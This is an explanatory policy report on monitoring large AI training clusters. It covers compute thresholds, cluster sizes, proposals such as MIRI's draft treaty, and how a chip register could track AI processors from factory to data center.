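# Monitoring large AI training clusters: which facilities would need oversight and how it could be done

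## What an AI training cluster is and why governments might monitor it

An AI training cluster is a large group of specialised processors, networked to work on a single computation, that a developer uses to produce an AI model. The biggest data centers now house more than 400,000 of these processors and can draw more electricity than the city of San Diego uses on average. Because the most capable models are produced in such facilities, researchers and some governments have asked whether a public authority could oversee advanced AI by monitoring where the clusters are, who uses them, for what purpose, and under which safety conditions.

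### Training, reinforcement learning and inference

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start as random values. During training, software runs text or other data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this with each new batch of data. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Running the finished model is called inference. During inference, the weights stay fixed and the chips only compute answers.

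The boundary between training and inference matters for monitoring, and it is less clean than these definitions suggest. Much of the work in reinforcement learning consists of generating attempts, which for the chips is inference. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, as MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification points out, so an operator who claims to be serving customers and nothing else has made a claim that somebody would have to check. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that expects powerful AI built under present conditions to kill everyone, and it wants verification methods ready for an international halt.)

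Analysts measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, or FLOP. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the training of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A 2024 iPad Pro would need some 400,000 years to do that many operations, and a single Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, would need about 8,000 years at its peak speed. xAI used the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100s, which would finish in a month at peak speed. Real clusters run well below peak because chips sit idle until data arrives and hardware fails, so runs of this size can take months. The compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year.

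Adding chips helps training only if they can exchange data quickly. Typically, each group of chips processes its own share of the data and calculates its own corrections to the weights. The groups must pool these corrections before each new step of the run. Inference needs far less of this traffic because a copy of the model fits on a small group of chips that can answer queries independently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a slow connection to the outside. That connection can carry text answers but not the data exchange needed to train across many such groups.

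### What a large cluster looks like

The basic unit of a training cluster is the rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 AI chips on about half a square metre of floor. According to Epoch AI, it uses over 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in an ordinary data center. Air cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to chillers or cooling towers outside the building. Backup generators and an electrical substation usually stand nearby.

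Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), shows how quickly these parts can be assembled into a large facility. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, workers began clearing land in February 2025, and by October the site had a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors, which would fill some 1,500 racks of the kind just described. A second cluster of 110,000 newer GB300 processors followed by April 2026, and at least 220,000 more by June. Epoch estimates the total cost at $35.8 billion. Gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi helped to power the site quickly. The site thus holds several clusters, and three companies use them: SpaceXAI, the AI developer Anthropic, and Cursor, which makes programming tools.

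Sites mix chips of different makes and generations, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. They add up the peak speeds of all the chips and divide by the peak speed of one H100, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes as 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. The first 110,000 processors at Colossus 2 come to about 278,000 H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory and networking, so two sites with the same figure may differ a good deal in how well they can train a large model.

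The other common measure of a cluster's size is power. "IT power" is the electrical capacity that the computing hardware needs, and cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%. Epoch AI reports that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, with or without overheads, because of idle time and maintenance.

### How large the clusters are now

In September 2026, Epoch ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operational AI data center, at about 946 megawatts (MW) of IT power. By the November update of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had passed it with 1,037 MW. By the end of November, Epoch had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW. The five largest sites at that point were:

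| Site | Owner | Users | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

In most rows, companies other than the chips' owner use some or all of the chips. The sites also rank differently by power than by computing speed. Abilene, for example, has less power than New Carlisle but a higher computing speed, because the two sites use different chips.

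These are estimates from satellite images, permits and company documents. Epoch reckons that its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the true order of the top two sites in September and early November could easily have been the reverse. Coverage is a bigger gap, as Epoch's database held an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in it are American. The Chinese sites that Epoch has measured are much smaller. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* give Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW.

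AI training clusters are growing so fast that any rule based on a fixed size would soon be outdated. Epoch AI calculated that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubled every seven months between August 2024 and June 2026. The record for power doubled every ten months, according to its *AI data centers*. Computing capacity has grown faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt.

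### Why compute is a candidate for monitoring

Building a model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Data, code and finished weights are files, so anyone who obtains them can copy them, and the original owner may never notice. Chips are physical objects that have to be manufactured and kept somewhere. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to make the standard case for compute as a point of oversight. The paper, written by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, names four properties of compute that support this case.

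Large-scale compute is detectable because a frontier cluster needs thousands of chips, a great deal of power and, in most designs, cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. It is excludable because a manufacturer can refuse to sell chips and a cloud provider can cut off a customer, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. A small number of companies also dominate the critical steps of the supply chain, so a government has few points to monitor.

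It is easier to detect and count AI chips than to determine how they are used. Epoch can often estimate a site's capacity from the fans on its chillers and still not know who rents the chips, because the contracts are secret. Sastry and colleagues write that compute can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". That seems right for the number of chips in a hall, but it is too optimistic for what the chips did last month. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that a determined state could get around the technical checks on chip use until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of open problems.

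The supply of AI chips is still concentrated, though it may become less so. These chips depend on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that feed data to the processor quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's usable supply of this memory in 2026 is 73 times that of Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows.

Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring could leak commercial secrets, threaten personal privacy and concentrate power in whoever runs the system. They recommend leaving small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing alone, which is easiest to do while dangerous models are expensive to train.

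### Compute as a proxy for danger

A narrow model trained on little compute can have dangerous capabilities, and Sastry and colleagues give specialised military systems as an example that compute rules would miss. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with fewer operations each year, so a threshold that once covered every worrying model will gradually miss some. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many modest sites. Conversely, a huge cluster may be running models that only answer harmless questions.

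Advocates of compute monitoring mostly concede the point. MIRI calls training compute a "useful, though imperfect, proxy" for capabilities. Scher and Thiergart say that an ideal agreement might allow dangerous development only after international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. They say they use compute thresholds because the field does not yet understand safety well enough to specify such a rule. Baker and colleagues distinguish between whether a developer stayed under a compute limit and whether staying under it reduces the risk the limit was meant to address. Verification cannot settle the second question. Compute therefore seems most useful for identifying the few developers whose work deserves a closer look, while determining whether a particular model is safe requires testing the model.

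The difficulty is greater for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Nobody knows how much compute AGI would take, because it has no agreed definition and the amount would change as algorithms improve. No known pattern of power use or network traffic would distinguish a training run that will produce AGI from one that will produce a slightly better chatbot. Monitoring proposals are therefore based on capacity and scale. Baker and colleagues, for example, define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips working for multiple months.

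An authority can use a site's computing capacity to judge what is possible there. At its late-November size, Colossus 2 could in theory, at peak speed, do all the computation used to train Grok 4 in about two days. The same chips could also serve customers all year or run dozens of smaller experiments, and the building would look much the same from above.

### Three aims that call for different monitoring

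Under domestic safety regulation, a government oversees developers on its own territory and can legally demand reports and records, send inspectors and punish companies that lie. It mainly needs to know who is conducting a large training run and whether that developer meets the safety conditions. MIRI notes that domestic companies tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break the law, so some of the more demanding verification tools would be excessive.

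Export controls aim to limit the total computing power a rival state accumulates, regardless of how it uses any one cluster. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An authority with this aim has to track chips from seller to buyer and detect when they end up elsewhere, but it doesn't need to know what any training run was for. Baker and colleagues suggest that if exporting states could verify how foreign buyers use their chips, they might replace country-wide bans, which also affect harmless users, with narrower rules.

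An agreement between rival states is the hardest case, because the party that cheats may be a government with its own intelligence services and chip industry. Each side would need evidence that the other's declared clusters were used as recorded and that no undeclared clusters existed, without either side handing over model weights or military secrets. Monitoring might also have to cover fairly small sites. Scher and Thiergart point out that a ban on large runs would push cheats towards many scattered facilities of perhaps 5,000 chips each, which a domestic regulator could reasonably ignore. Both their report and that of Baker and colleagues describe how states could verify a future agreement rather than an existing one.

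The aims can help or hinder one another. Scher and Thiergart suggest that if export controls and strong security around model weights preserved an American lead, the US government could govern frontier development through domestic law alone, at least for a while. Export controls also concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments would need to join an agreement. But Sastry and colleagues list smuggling and the growth of separate supply chains among the likely reactions to controls on compute, and either would make a rival's chips harder to count later.

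### The order of the work

Whatever its aim, an authority first decides which facilities need oversight. It then tracks chips from the factory and looks for large undeclared sites. Once it has a list, it can assess the existing oversight of each site, decide what operators and developers must report, and attach safety conditions to large training runs. After that, it can check what a cluster did, using records or devices on and around the chips. The authority also needs the power to do all this and a plan for responding to violations.

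## Deciding which facilities need oversight

A monitoring rule needs a threshold that operators can check before they buy chips and that inspectors can check afterwards. Researchers and governments have set thresholds ranging from 16 H100s to about 100,000. The thresholds differ partly because their drafters disagree about risk, but more because the rules measure different things and are expected to prevent different things.

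### What to measure

The total FLOP of a training run is the measure closest to what regulators worry about, since larger runs tend to produce more capable models. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and this provision is in force. The total is the same wherever the run happens, so a developer can't get under a threshold by splitting the run among ten buildings. But an authority can't determine the total by inspecting a building, so it has to start from the developer's own figure, which is only a forecast before the run and still needs checking afterward.

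An authority can calculate a cluster's speed, in FLOP/s, from a list of its chips before any training begins. But speed measures only what a site could do, and a slower cluster can perform the same total computation by running for longer.

A simple chip count is even easier to inspect, but a fixed threshold, such as 50,000 chips, would exempt more computing power with each new generation of chips. Each GB200 processor at Colossus 2, for example, does the work of about two and a half H100s.

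Electrical power has the advantage that utilities already meter it. A US executive order of July 2025, reproduced in *Exhibit N EO 14318* (2026), defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data generation. The order is meant to speed up construction rather than provide oversight, but it shows that a government can write a legal definition in megawatts. However, the same amount of power supports different amounts of computing at different sites. Epoch AI estimates that 100 MW supports about 79,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle, 124,000 at Abilene and 48,000 at Huawei's site at Horinger. A power threshold therefore allows the most computing to whoever owns the most efficient chips, which seems backwards if the aim is to find the most capable developers.

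Network bandwidth shows whether chips in the same building can train a model together. It is also the easiest property to change, because re-cabling a data hall takes far less time than building one.

Spending and revenue thresholds identify companies rather than facilities. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a cluster of 100,000 would cost about $3 billion, not including the building, so a high spending threshold would exempt nearly all universities and small firms. California's 2025 law on frontier AI places its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. However, a revenue threshold misses government laboratories and investor-funded start-ups that aren't selling anything yet.

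No single measure is enough to decide which facilities need oversight. Hardware capacity suits a rule for operators, who know what they have installed. But a developer may rent chips from several operators, none of whom sees the whole training run, so a rule based on total FLOP should apply to developers, who know what they ran.

### Converting chips into training runs

Converting between the two takes one multiplication:

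total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a large run. An H100's peak speed is about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and 90 days contain about 7.8 million seconds. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s therefore perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and 10,000 perform about 3 × 10^25. Sixteen H100s running for a year perform 2 × 10^23. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 3,250 H100s running for 90 days.

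Specifying "16-bit" in the threshold affects which facilities it covers. Chips can represent each number with 16 binary digits or with 8, and the shorter format is less precise but lets an H100 work twice as fast. A threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s is therefore equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits and about 50,000 at 8. A site with the 81,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch attributes to Horinger would be below the threshold at 16 bits but above it at 8.

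*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from MIRI that no state has adopted. It rates chips by total processing performance, which is the number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each input. Halving the bits doubles the speed, so the product stays about the same. An H100 scores 15,824 in any format, in units of a trillion bit-operations per second. For training runs, the draft counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot shrink the total by changing format.

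### Three lines compared

The best-known threshold for clusters comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It covered machines in a single data center, connected by networking of over 100 Gbit/s, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI (Federal Register, 2023). The order did not specify a numerical precision for these operations. The values were interim, and the Secretary of Commerce was to replace them and then update them regularly. The order also set a threshold for models of 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data.

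Baker and colleagues set the threshold at thousands of high-end AI chips controlled by one entity, even if the chips sit in many locations. The threshold's vagueness is partly deliberate. They avoid tying it to any current chip because today's industrial hardware may be consumer hardware in a future year.

The MIRI draft covers any set of AI chips with a computing capacity above 16 H100-equivalents or more than 1,280 GB of memory, the total for 16 H100s. Ten of Nvidia's H200 chips, with 141 GB each, would exceed the memory limit, although they compute no faster than ten H100s.

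| | US executive order, 2023 | Baker study, 2025 | MIRI draft treaty, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster line | 10^20 FLOP/s | Thousands of high-end chips | Over 16 H100-equivalents, or over 1,280 GB of memory |
| In H100s | About 100,000 (16-bit) or 50,000 (8-bit) | Thousands | 16 |
| Which chips count together | One data center, networked at over 100 Gbit/s | All that one entity controls | Same place, or linked at over 25 Gbit/s, or working together |
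| Related limit on a run | 10^26 FLOP: report | What such a cluster does in several months | 10^22 FLOP: approval and monitoring; 10^24: prohibition |
| Status | Revoked | Research definition | Proposal |

The executive order covered a cluster only if it met every condition, so slow links or splitting it between two buildings could take it out of scope. The draft treaty requires only one condition, so 24 H100s in one building count even if they aren't connected to each other.

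Dividing each run limit by the cluster line beside it explains much of the remaining difference. At 40% utilisation, a cluster right at the executive order's line needs 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster a tenth of that size would need nearly ten months, which is slow but feasible. The order's cluster line therefore could not prevent anyone from training a large model on an unreported cluster. It didn't have to, because its purpose was to collect information from a few large companies, and developers had to report the run itself separately. The biological run limit is even easier to reach on a cluster below the line, since 16 H100s could perform 10^23 operations in about six months.

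The draft treaty's cluster threshold has to make a forbidden training run impractical for anyone trying to hide it. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. With the more cautious assumptions used above, the times are 18 days and five years. They also chose 16 because very few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, so hobbyists would rarely exceed the threshold by accident, and because a lower threshold would be harder to enforce. They acknowledge that it may still have to drop to 8, and they describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

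Baker and colleagues set an intermediate threshold because they asked what states could realistically verify. Verification often relies on sampling and approximate measurement, so a small violation can fall within the margin of error. A much lower threshold would also intrude on consumer hardware. They add that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips may be practical, since frontier development was already near that scale in early 2025.

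The limit on cluster size determines how long other states would have to notice a secret run that broke an agreement, and two proposals set limits that differ tenfold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, only four of which name thresholds. Two of those four, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, would require a licence for runs above 10^25 FLOP and ban runs above 10^27. But Miotti and colleagues would cap clusters at 10^19 FLOP/s, and Aguirre would cap them at 10^20. A cluster at the lower limit would take about eight years to perform a 10^27 FLOP run, while one at the higher limit would take under ten months.

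### How thresholds age

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, but estimates of how much less vary widely. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of about threefold a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, gives a range of published estimates from threefold to 60-fold. The estimates probably differ partly because researchers measure different things. For example, a study of how well models predict text will miss improvements that appear only on practical tasks.

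The choice of estimate makes a large difference within two years. The table applies four rates from that range to a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today, or 3,250 H100s running for 90 days.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Gain over two years | FLOP then needed for the same capability | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 360 |
| 6-fold | 36-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 | 90 |
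| 16-fold | 256-fold | 3.9 × 10^22 | 13 |
| 60-fold | 3,600-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 | 1 |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a regulator who lowers the threshold every year or two can probably keep up. If it falls 16-fold a year, a capability that now needs a sizeable data center would fit under the MIRI draft's 16-chip threshold within two years. It is unclear whether a rate like 60-fold could last that long or would apply to the abilities that matter most for safety, but a rule that works only if the lowest estimate is right is fragile.

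Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, close to two years of progress at the threefold rate. A schedule that lowers the threshold by a fixed percentage each year would not have accounted for this jump.

Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing, which is a reason to raise the threshold. If frontier training compute continues to grow fivefold a year, a threshold set at today's largest run will be 4% of the largest run in two years. Many more developers will be above it, including some whose models are by then ordinary. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more routine work, while the compute needed to train a model with a given dangerous capability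 falls below it. Raising the threshold would reduce paperwork but leave more dangerous models without oversight.

Restricting compute may also slow the efficiency gains that make thresholds outdated. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need chips to develop and test new algorithms. MIRI does not rely on this effect. Its draft treaty would also restrict research into more capable general AI, and it regards the 16-chip threshold as plausibly sufficient only in combination with those restrictions. Few governments would accept such restrictions just to keep a reporting rule effective, so ordinary regulators should expect their thresholds to become outdated.

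### Reinforcement learning and heavy inference

Older thresholds were set on the assumption that most of a model's capability comes from one long initial training run. Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to count, because a developer who counts only the operations used to adjust the weights could report a much smaller run than one who also counts those used to generate the model's attempts at tasks. The executive order referred to the computing power with which a model "was trained", which could mean either. The MIRI draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, and explicitly includes reinforcement learning and self-play. A clear rule would also count the operations used to generate attempts.

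According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with additional training, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original run. Anyone who downloads a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train could therefore modify it with under 10^23. Scher and colleagues would prohibit further training above 10^23 FLOP on any model that predates the agreement. For a domestic rule, the simplest solution is to count compute cumulatively, so that each model's total includes the compute used to train the model it came from.

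Inference is harder to fit in. A developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and selecting the best, and none of this adds to the training total. *Beyond Training* finds that every regime it surveys attaches duties to training compute and none attaches any to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a combined score:

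score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The weights a and b express how much each kind of compute adds to capability. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in inference compute would raise the score as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute. Inference compute does affect capability, but the score would make an awkward legal threshold because inference compute depends on how each user runs the model. A developer could not know the score before training, and a customer with a large budget could push a model over the threshold long after its release.

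The gap may be smaller than it appears for a rule about facilities, because a threshold in FLOP/s covers a large site whether its chips are used for training or inference. Barnett makes the related point that if dangerous levels of inference need a great deal of compute, only large clusters that are already monitored may be able to supply it. This argument fails for a model that is dangerous in ordinary use, since a single copy runs on a few chips. Once somebody has copied the weights, no plausible facility threshold would cover every place the model can run.

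### Training spread over several sites

If the rules define a facility as a single building, a developer could avoid oversight by splitting its chips between sites. Suppose a developer has two sites with 60,000 H100s each, joined by a fast private link. Based on 16-bit performance, neither site would have met the executive order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, although together they exceed it by about a fifth. The link would not have made them count as one cluster, because Section 4.2(b) of the order required the machines to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter".

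The heavy data traffic of training used to make it inefficient to split a run across sites, but this is becoming less of a problem. Barnett reports that frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish methods for training with less communication. Reinforcement learning also makes splitting easier because it requires fewer updates to pass between devices, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to keep using a few large sites if there are no restrictions, so split training is less of a concern for a domestic regulator than for the drafters of a treaty.

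On paper, a rule can cover a developer that splits its chips between two sites in several ways. It can add up all the chips under one owner's control, as Baker and colleagues do, but that would also group together a cloud company's hundreds of unrelated customers and miss a tenant who rents modest clusters from five different companies. Counting all chips that work on the same training run fits the concern better. The MIRI draft includes this test alongside tests for co-location and bandwidth.

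That definition would be hard to enforce. Five clusters of 16 H100s, each permitted on its own, could together perform 10^24 operations in a year if they lost nothing to slow communication. The draft would prohibit this, but an inspector who visited one of the five would find a lawful cluster. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which is why the draft's 1,280 GB condition matters. A cluster with little memory cannot hold a large model, and dividing a model between distant sites takes far more traffic than giving each site a full copy and its own share of the data. If that were not enough, governments could lower the permitted cluster size or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Barnett concedes that a lower limit would make chip tracking more intrusive and that competent adversaries might disguise their traffic.

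### Are compute thresholds worth having?

The AI researcher Sara Hooker rejects the approach more fundamentally. According to the summary of her argument in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The same paper describes another way around a threshold, distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one and gets comparable abilities with much less compute. The small model may fall below every threshold even though its abilities come from a training run far above them.

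These criticisms are stronger against a rule that treats everything below the compute threshold as safe than against one that uses compute to decide where to look first. Some defenders of thresholds accept this more limited role. *Beyond Training* describes one group that supports thresholds as a practical device but also wants capability evaluations and monitoring after release. It describes another that has proposed a method for defining, measuring and updating cumulative thresholds under the EU AI Act, although the method covers only training and leaves inference as an open problem.

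Timing is another reason to use a compute threshold despite Hooker's objection. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training according to what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict this before the run, and evaluations can't be done until there is a model to test. Compute is one of the few quantities that a developer can state and an authority can roughly check before a run begins. Anyone who wants some oversight before training will probably need a compute threshold or a close substitute, such as a spending threshold. Hooker's objection is then a reason to revise the threshold often and to attach modest consequences to crossing it.

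Regulators need evidence to revise a threshold, and the MIRI draft suggests a useful way to get it. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be legal but monitored, and the authority could evaluate the resulting models. If those models began to show worrying abilities, the authority would know that the threshold was out of date. A domestic regulator could do the same by testing a sample of models trained with compute just above its lowest threshold.

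An authority cannot keep lowering the threshold indefinitely, however. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the threshold falls, finding hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail. Even without concealment, the number of facilities to consider rises steeply. They cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, roughly the draw of 10,000 H100s, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. These figures overstate the number of AI clusters because they include data centers that do no AI work, but an authority would still have to rule those out.

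### An illustrative tiered scheme

A tiered rule avoids relying on a single number. The scheme below illustrates such a rule for domestic regulation. It doesn't come from any law or published proposal, and its round numbers are based on the arithmetic above rather than any measurement of danger.

| Tier | Site capacity in H100-equivalents | What such a site could do in 90 days | Level of attention |
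|---|---|---|---|
| None | Under 1,000 | Under 3 × 10^24 FLOP | No routine duties |
| Register | 1,000 to 10,000 | Up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP | The authority knows that the site exists and who runs it |
| Report | 10,000 to 100,000 | Up to 3 × 10^26 FLOP | It also knows who the main users are and which large runs they plan |
| Examine | Over 100,000 | Over 3 × 10^26 FLOP | It can check those accounts and attach safety conditions |

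Capacity here means total processing performance, so choosing 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic doesn't affect a site's measured capacity. Sites that work on the same training run count as one. A developer also enters the "report" tier, wherever the chips are, if the cumulative training compute of any of its models exceeds 10^25 FLOP, including reinforcement learning and the compute of any model it builds on. The authority could also move a site up a tier if a model there had worrying evaluation results, or down if the operator showed that the site did only weather forecasting.

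All five of the largest sites in Epoch's ranking would fall well within the top tier, and a site of Horinger's size would be in the tier below. Since most of the world's AI computing capacity sits in relatively few large data centers, the upper tiers would cover much of it while leaving most owners of AI chips alone. The lowest threshold is the weakest because efficiency gains could quickly make it outdated. If efficiency triples each year, a 1,000-chip cluster could in two years match what 9,000 chips can train today, or 36,000 chips if efficiency grows sixfold each year. Reviewing the thresholds annually, with the power to change them quickly, would therefore matter more than getting them exactly right at the start.

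Other aims would call for different tiers. An export-control authority would add up a country's chips across all sites, since a thousand small clusters can hold as many chips as one large one. A treaty that halted frontier development would need a floor far below 1,000, because a cheating state would build clusters just under the floor.

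## Keeping track of AI chips from factory to data center

Whether a facility crosses a capacity threshold depends on how many chips it has, and the operator normally supplies that count. An authority could check the count against its own chip register, which would list the current owner and location of every AI chip above some level of performance. No government is publicly known to keep a complete register, though the US Congress is considering a bill that would let officials keep a partial one.

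### Tracking chips or tracking buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that an authority should track chips through the supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centers. A list of large buildings could miss a training run spread over many small ones, and covert sites may be hard to detect. Chips are more closely tied to the regulated activity than buildings are, and they come from a narrow supply chain, whereas many companies can build a warehouse with a power connection.

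The proposed tracking method has two steps. The authority first locates the chips, either by having owners declare them and inspectors count them or by watching new chips leave the factory. It then monitors them with cameras at the site or a location signal from the chip. Both steps have to work, because the authority cannot distinguish a chip that is missing from its records from one that was never made.

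Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centers. Companies already own millions of chips that no register covers, and a search for buildings produces evidence that doesn't depend on the people who fill in the register. If a site has enough power and cooling for 50,000 chips and the register lists 20,000 there, somebody has to explain the difference. Each method also makes the other easier. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored facility, the search for hidden sites only has to find chips that existed when the agreement began.

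### The few companies at the start of the chain

The table lists the main companies that handle a frontier AI chip before its first sale, and what each could reasonably report. These reporting duties are examples, and no law currently requires all of them.

| Company | What it supplies | What it could report |
|---|---|---|
| ASML (Netherlands) | The only extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon | Where each machine is, and when its engineers service it |
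| TSMC (Taiwan) | Almost all advanced processors, and most of the packaging that joins them to memory | Finished chips, by model, customer and serial number |
| SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | High-bandwidth memory | Memory stacks delivered, by customer |
| Nvidia, Google and other designers | Chip designs, which they pay TSMC to manufacture | The first buyer and delivery address of each chip |
| Server makers | Servers and racks | Which chips went into which server, and who bought it |

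An authority could check these reports against each other. Suppose each chip needs eight stacks of memory. If the memory makers report delivering 8.2 million stacks and the packaging plants report one million finished chips, 200,000 stacks are unaccounted for. They may be in a warehouse, have failed testing, or be inside 25,000 undeclared chips.

ASML's reports would help to establish that nobody was running an undeclared factory, though they would not help to find any particular chip. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. They conclude that tracking new chips is technically sufficient for now, since governments could halt production at a handful of plants as a last resort.

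That conclusion leaves out legal, commercial and political obstacles, which Koopmanschap and Barten say they did not assess. These are probably the bigger problem. A register built on TSMC's reports would miss chips from Chinese factories, which have no reason to report to the US government. Such a register could support American export controls, but an agreement between rival states would need a register that covers both supply chains.

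### What a register would record

Each chip would enter the register with a serial number and, ideally, a cryptographic key pair. The private key stays inside the chip and the register holds the matching public key, so the chip can later prove its identity by signing a message. Every later change of owner, location or condition would need an entry. The procedure below is an illustration, not the text of any law.

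| Event | Who reports it | What the register gains | How somebody could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Packaging plant and designer | Serial number, model, public key | Ordering through a front company |
| Sale | Seller and buyer, separately | New owner and intended site | Naming a false end-user |
| Installation | Operator | Building, server and date | Confirming chips that never arrived |
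| Resale or move | Old and new owners | New owner or address | Selling older chips privately |
| Failure | Operator and repairer | Old number out, replacement in | Reporting a working chip as broken |
| Scrapping | Approved recycler | Proof of destruction | Exporting "scrap" that still works |

Requiring both the seller and the buyer to report a sale lets officials follow up on chips that are unaccounted for. The entry for each shipment stays open until the operator confirms installation, and if it is still open after three months, an official has reason to call.

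If 5% of the chips in a 100,000-chip cluster failed each year (an assumed rate), 5,000 chips would legitimately leave the record, as many as in the covert facilities that worry Scher and Thiergart. An authority would therefore want to see dead chips, or at least a sample of them, before deleting their numbers from the record.

Inspectors can detect bulk diversion by checking a random sample of chips, but sampling works poorly when only a rack or two is missing. If an operator declares 10,000 chips but has secretly moved 100 of them elsewhere, an inspector who picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 16 are missing, the number at which the MIRI draft treaty's cluster rule begins to apply, the chance falls to 39%, and the inspector would have to check about 1,700 chips to restore it to 95%.

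### How much anyone can trace today

Public information already links most AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, they attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

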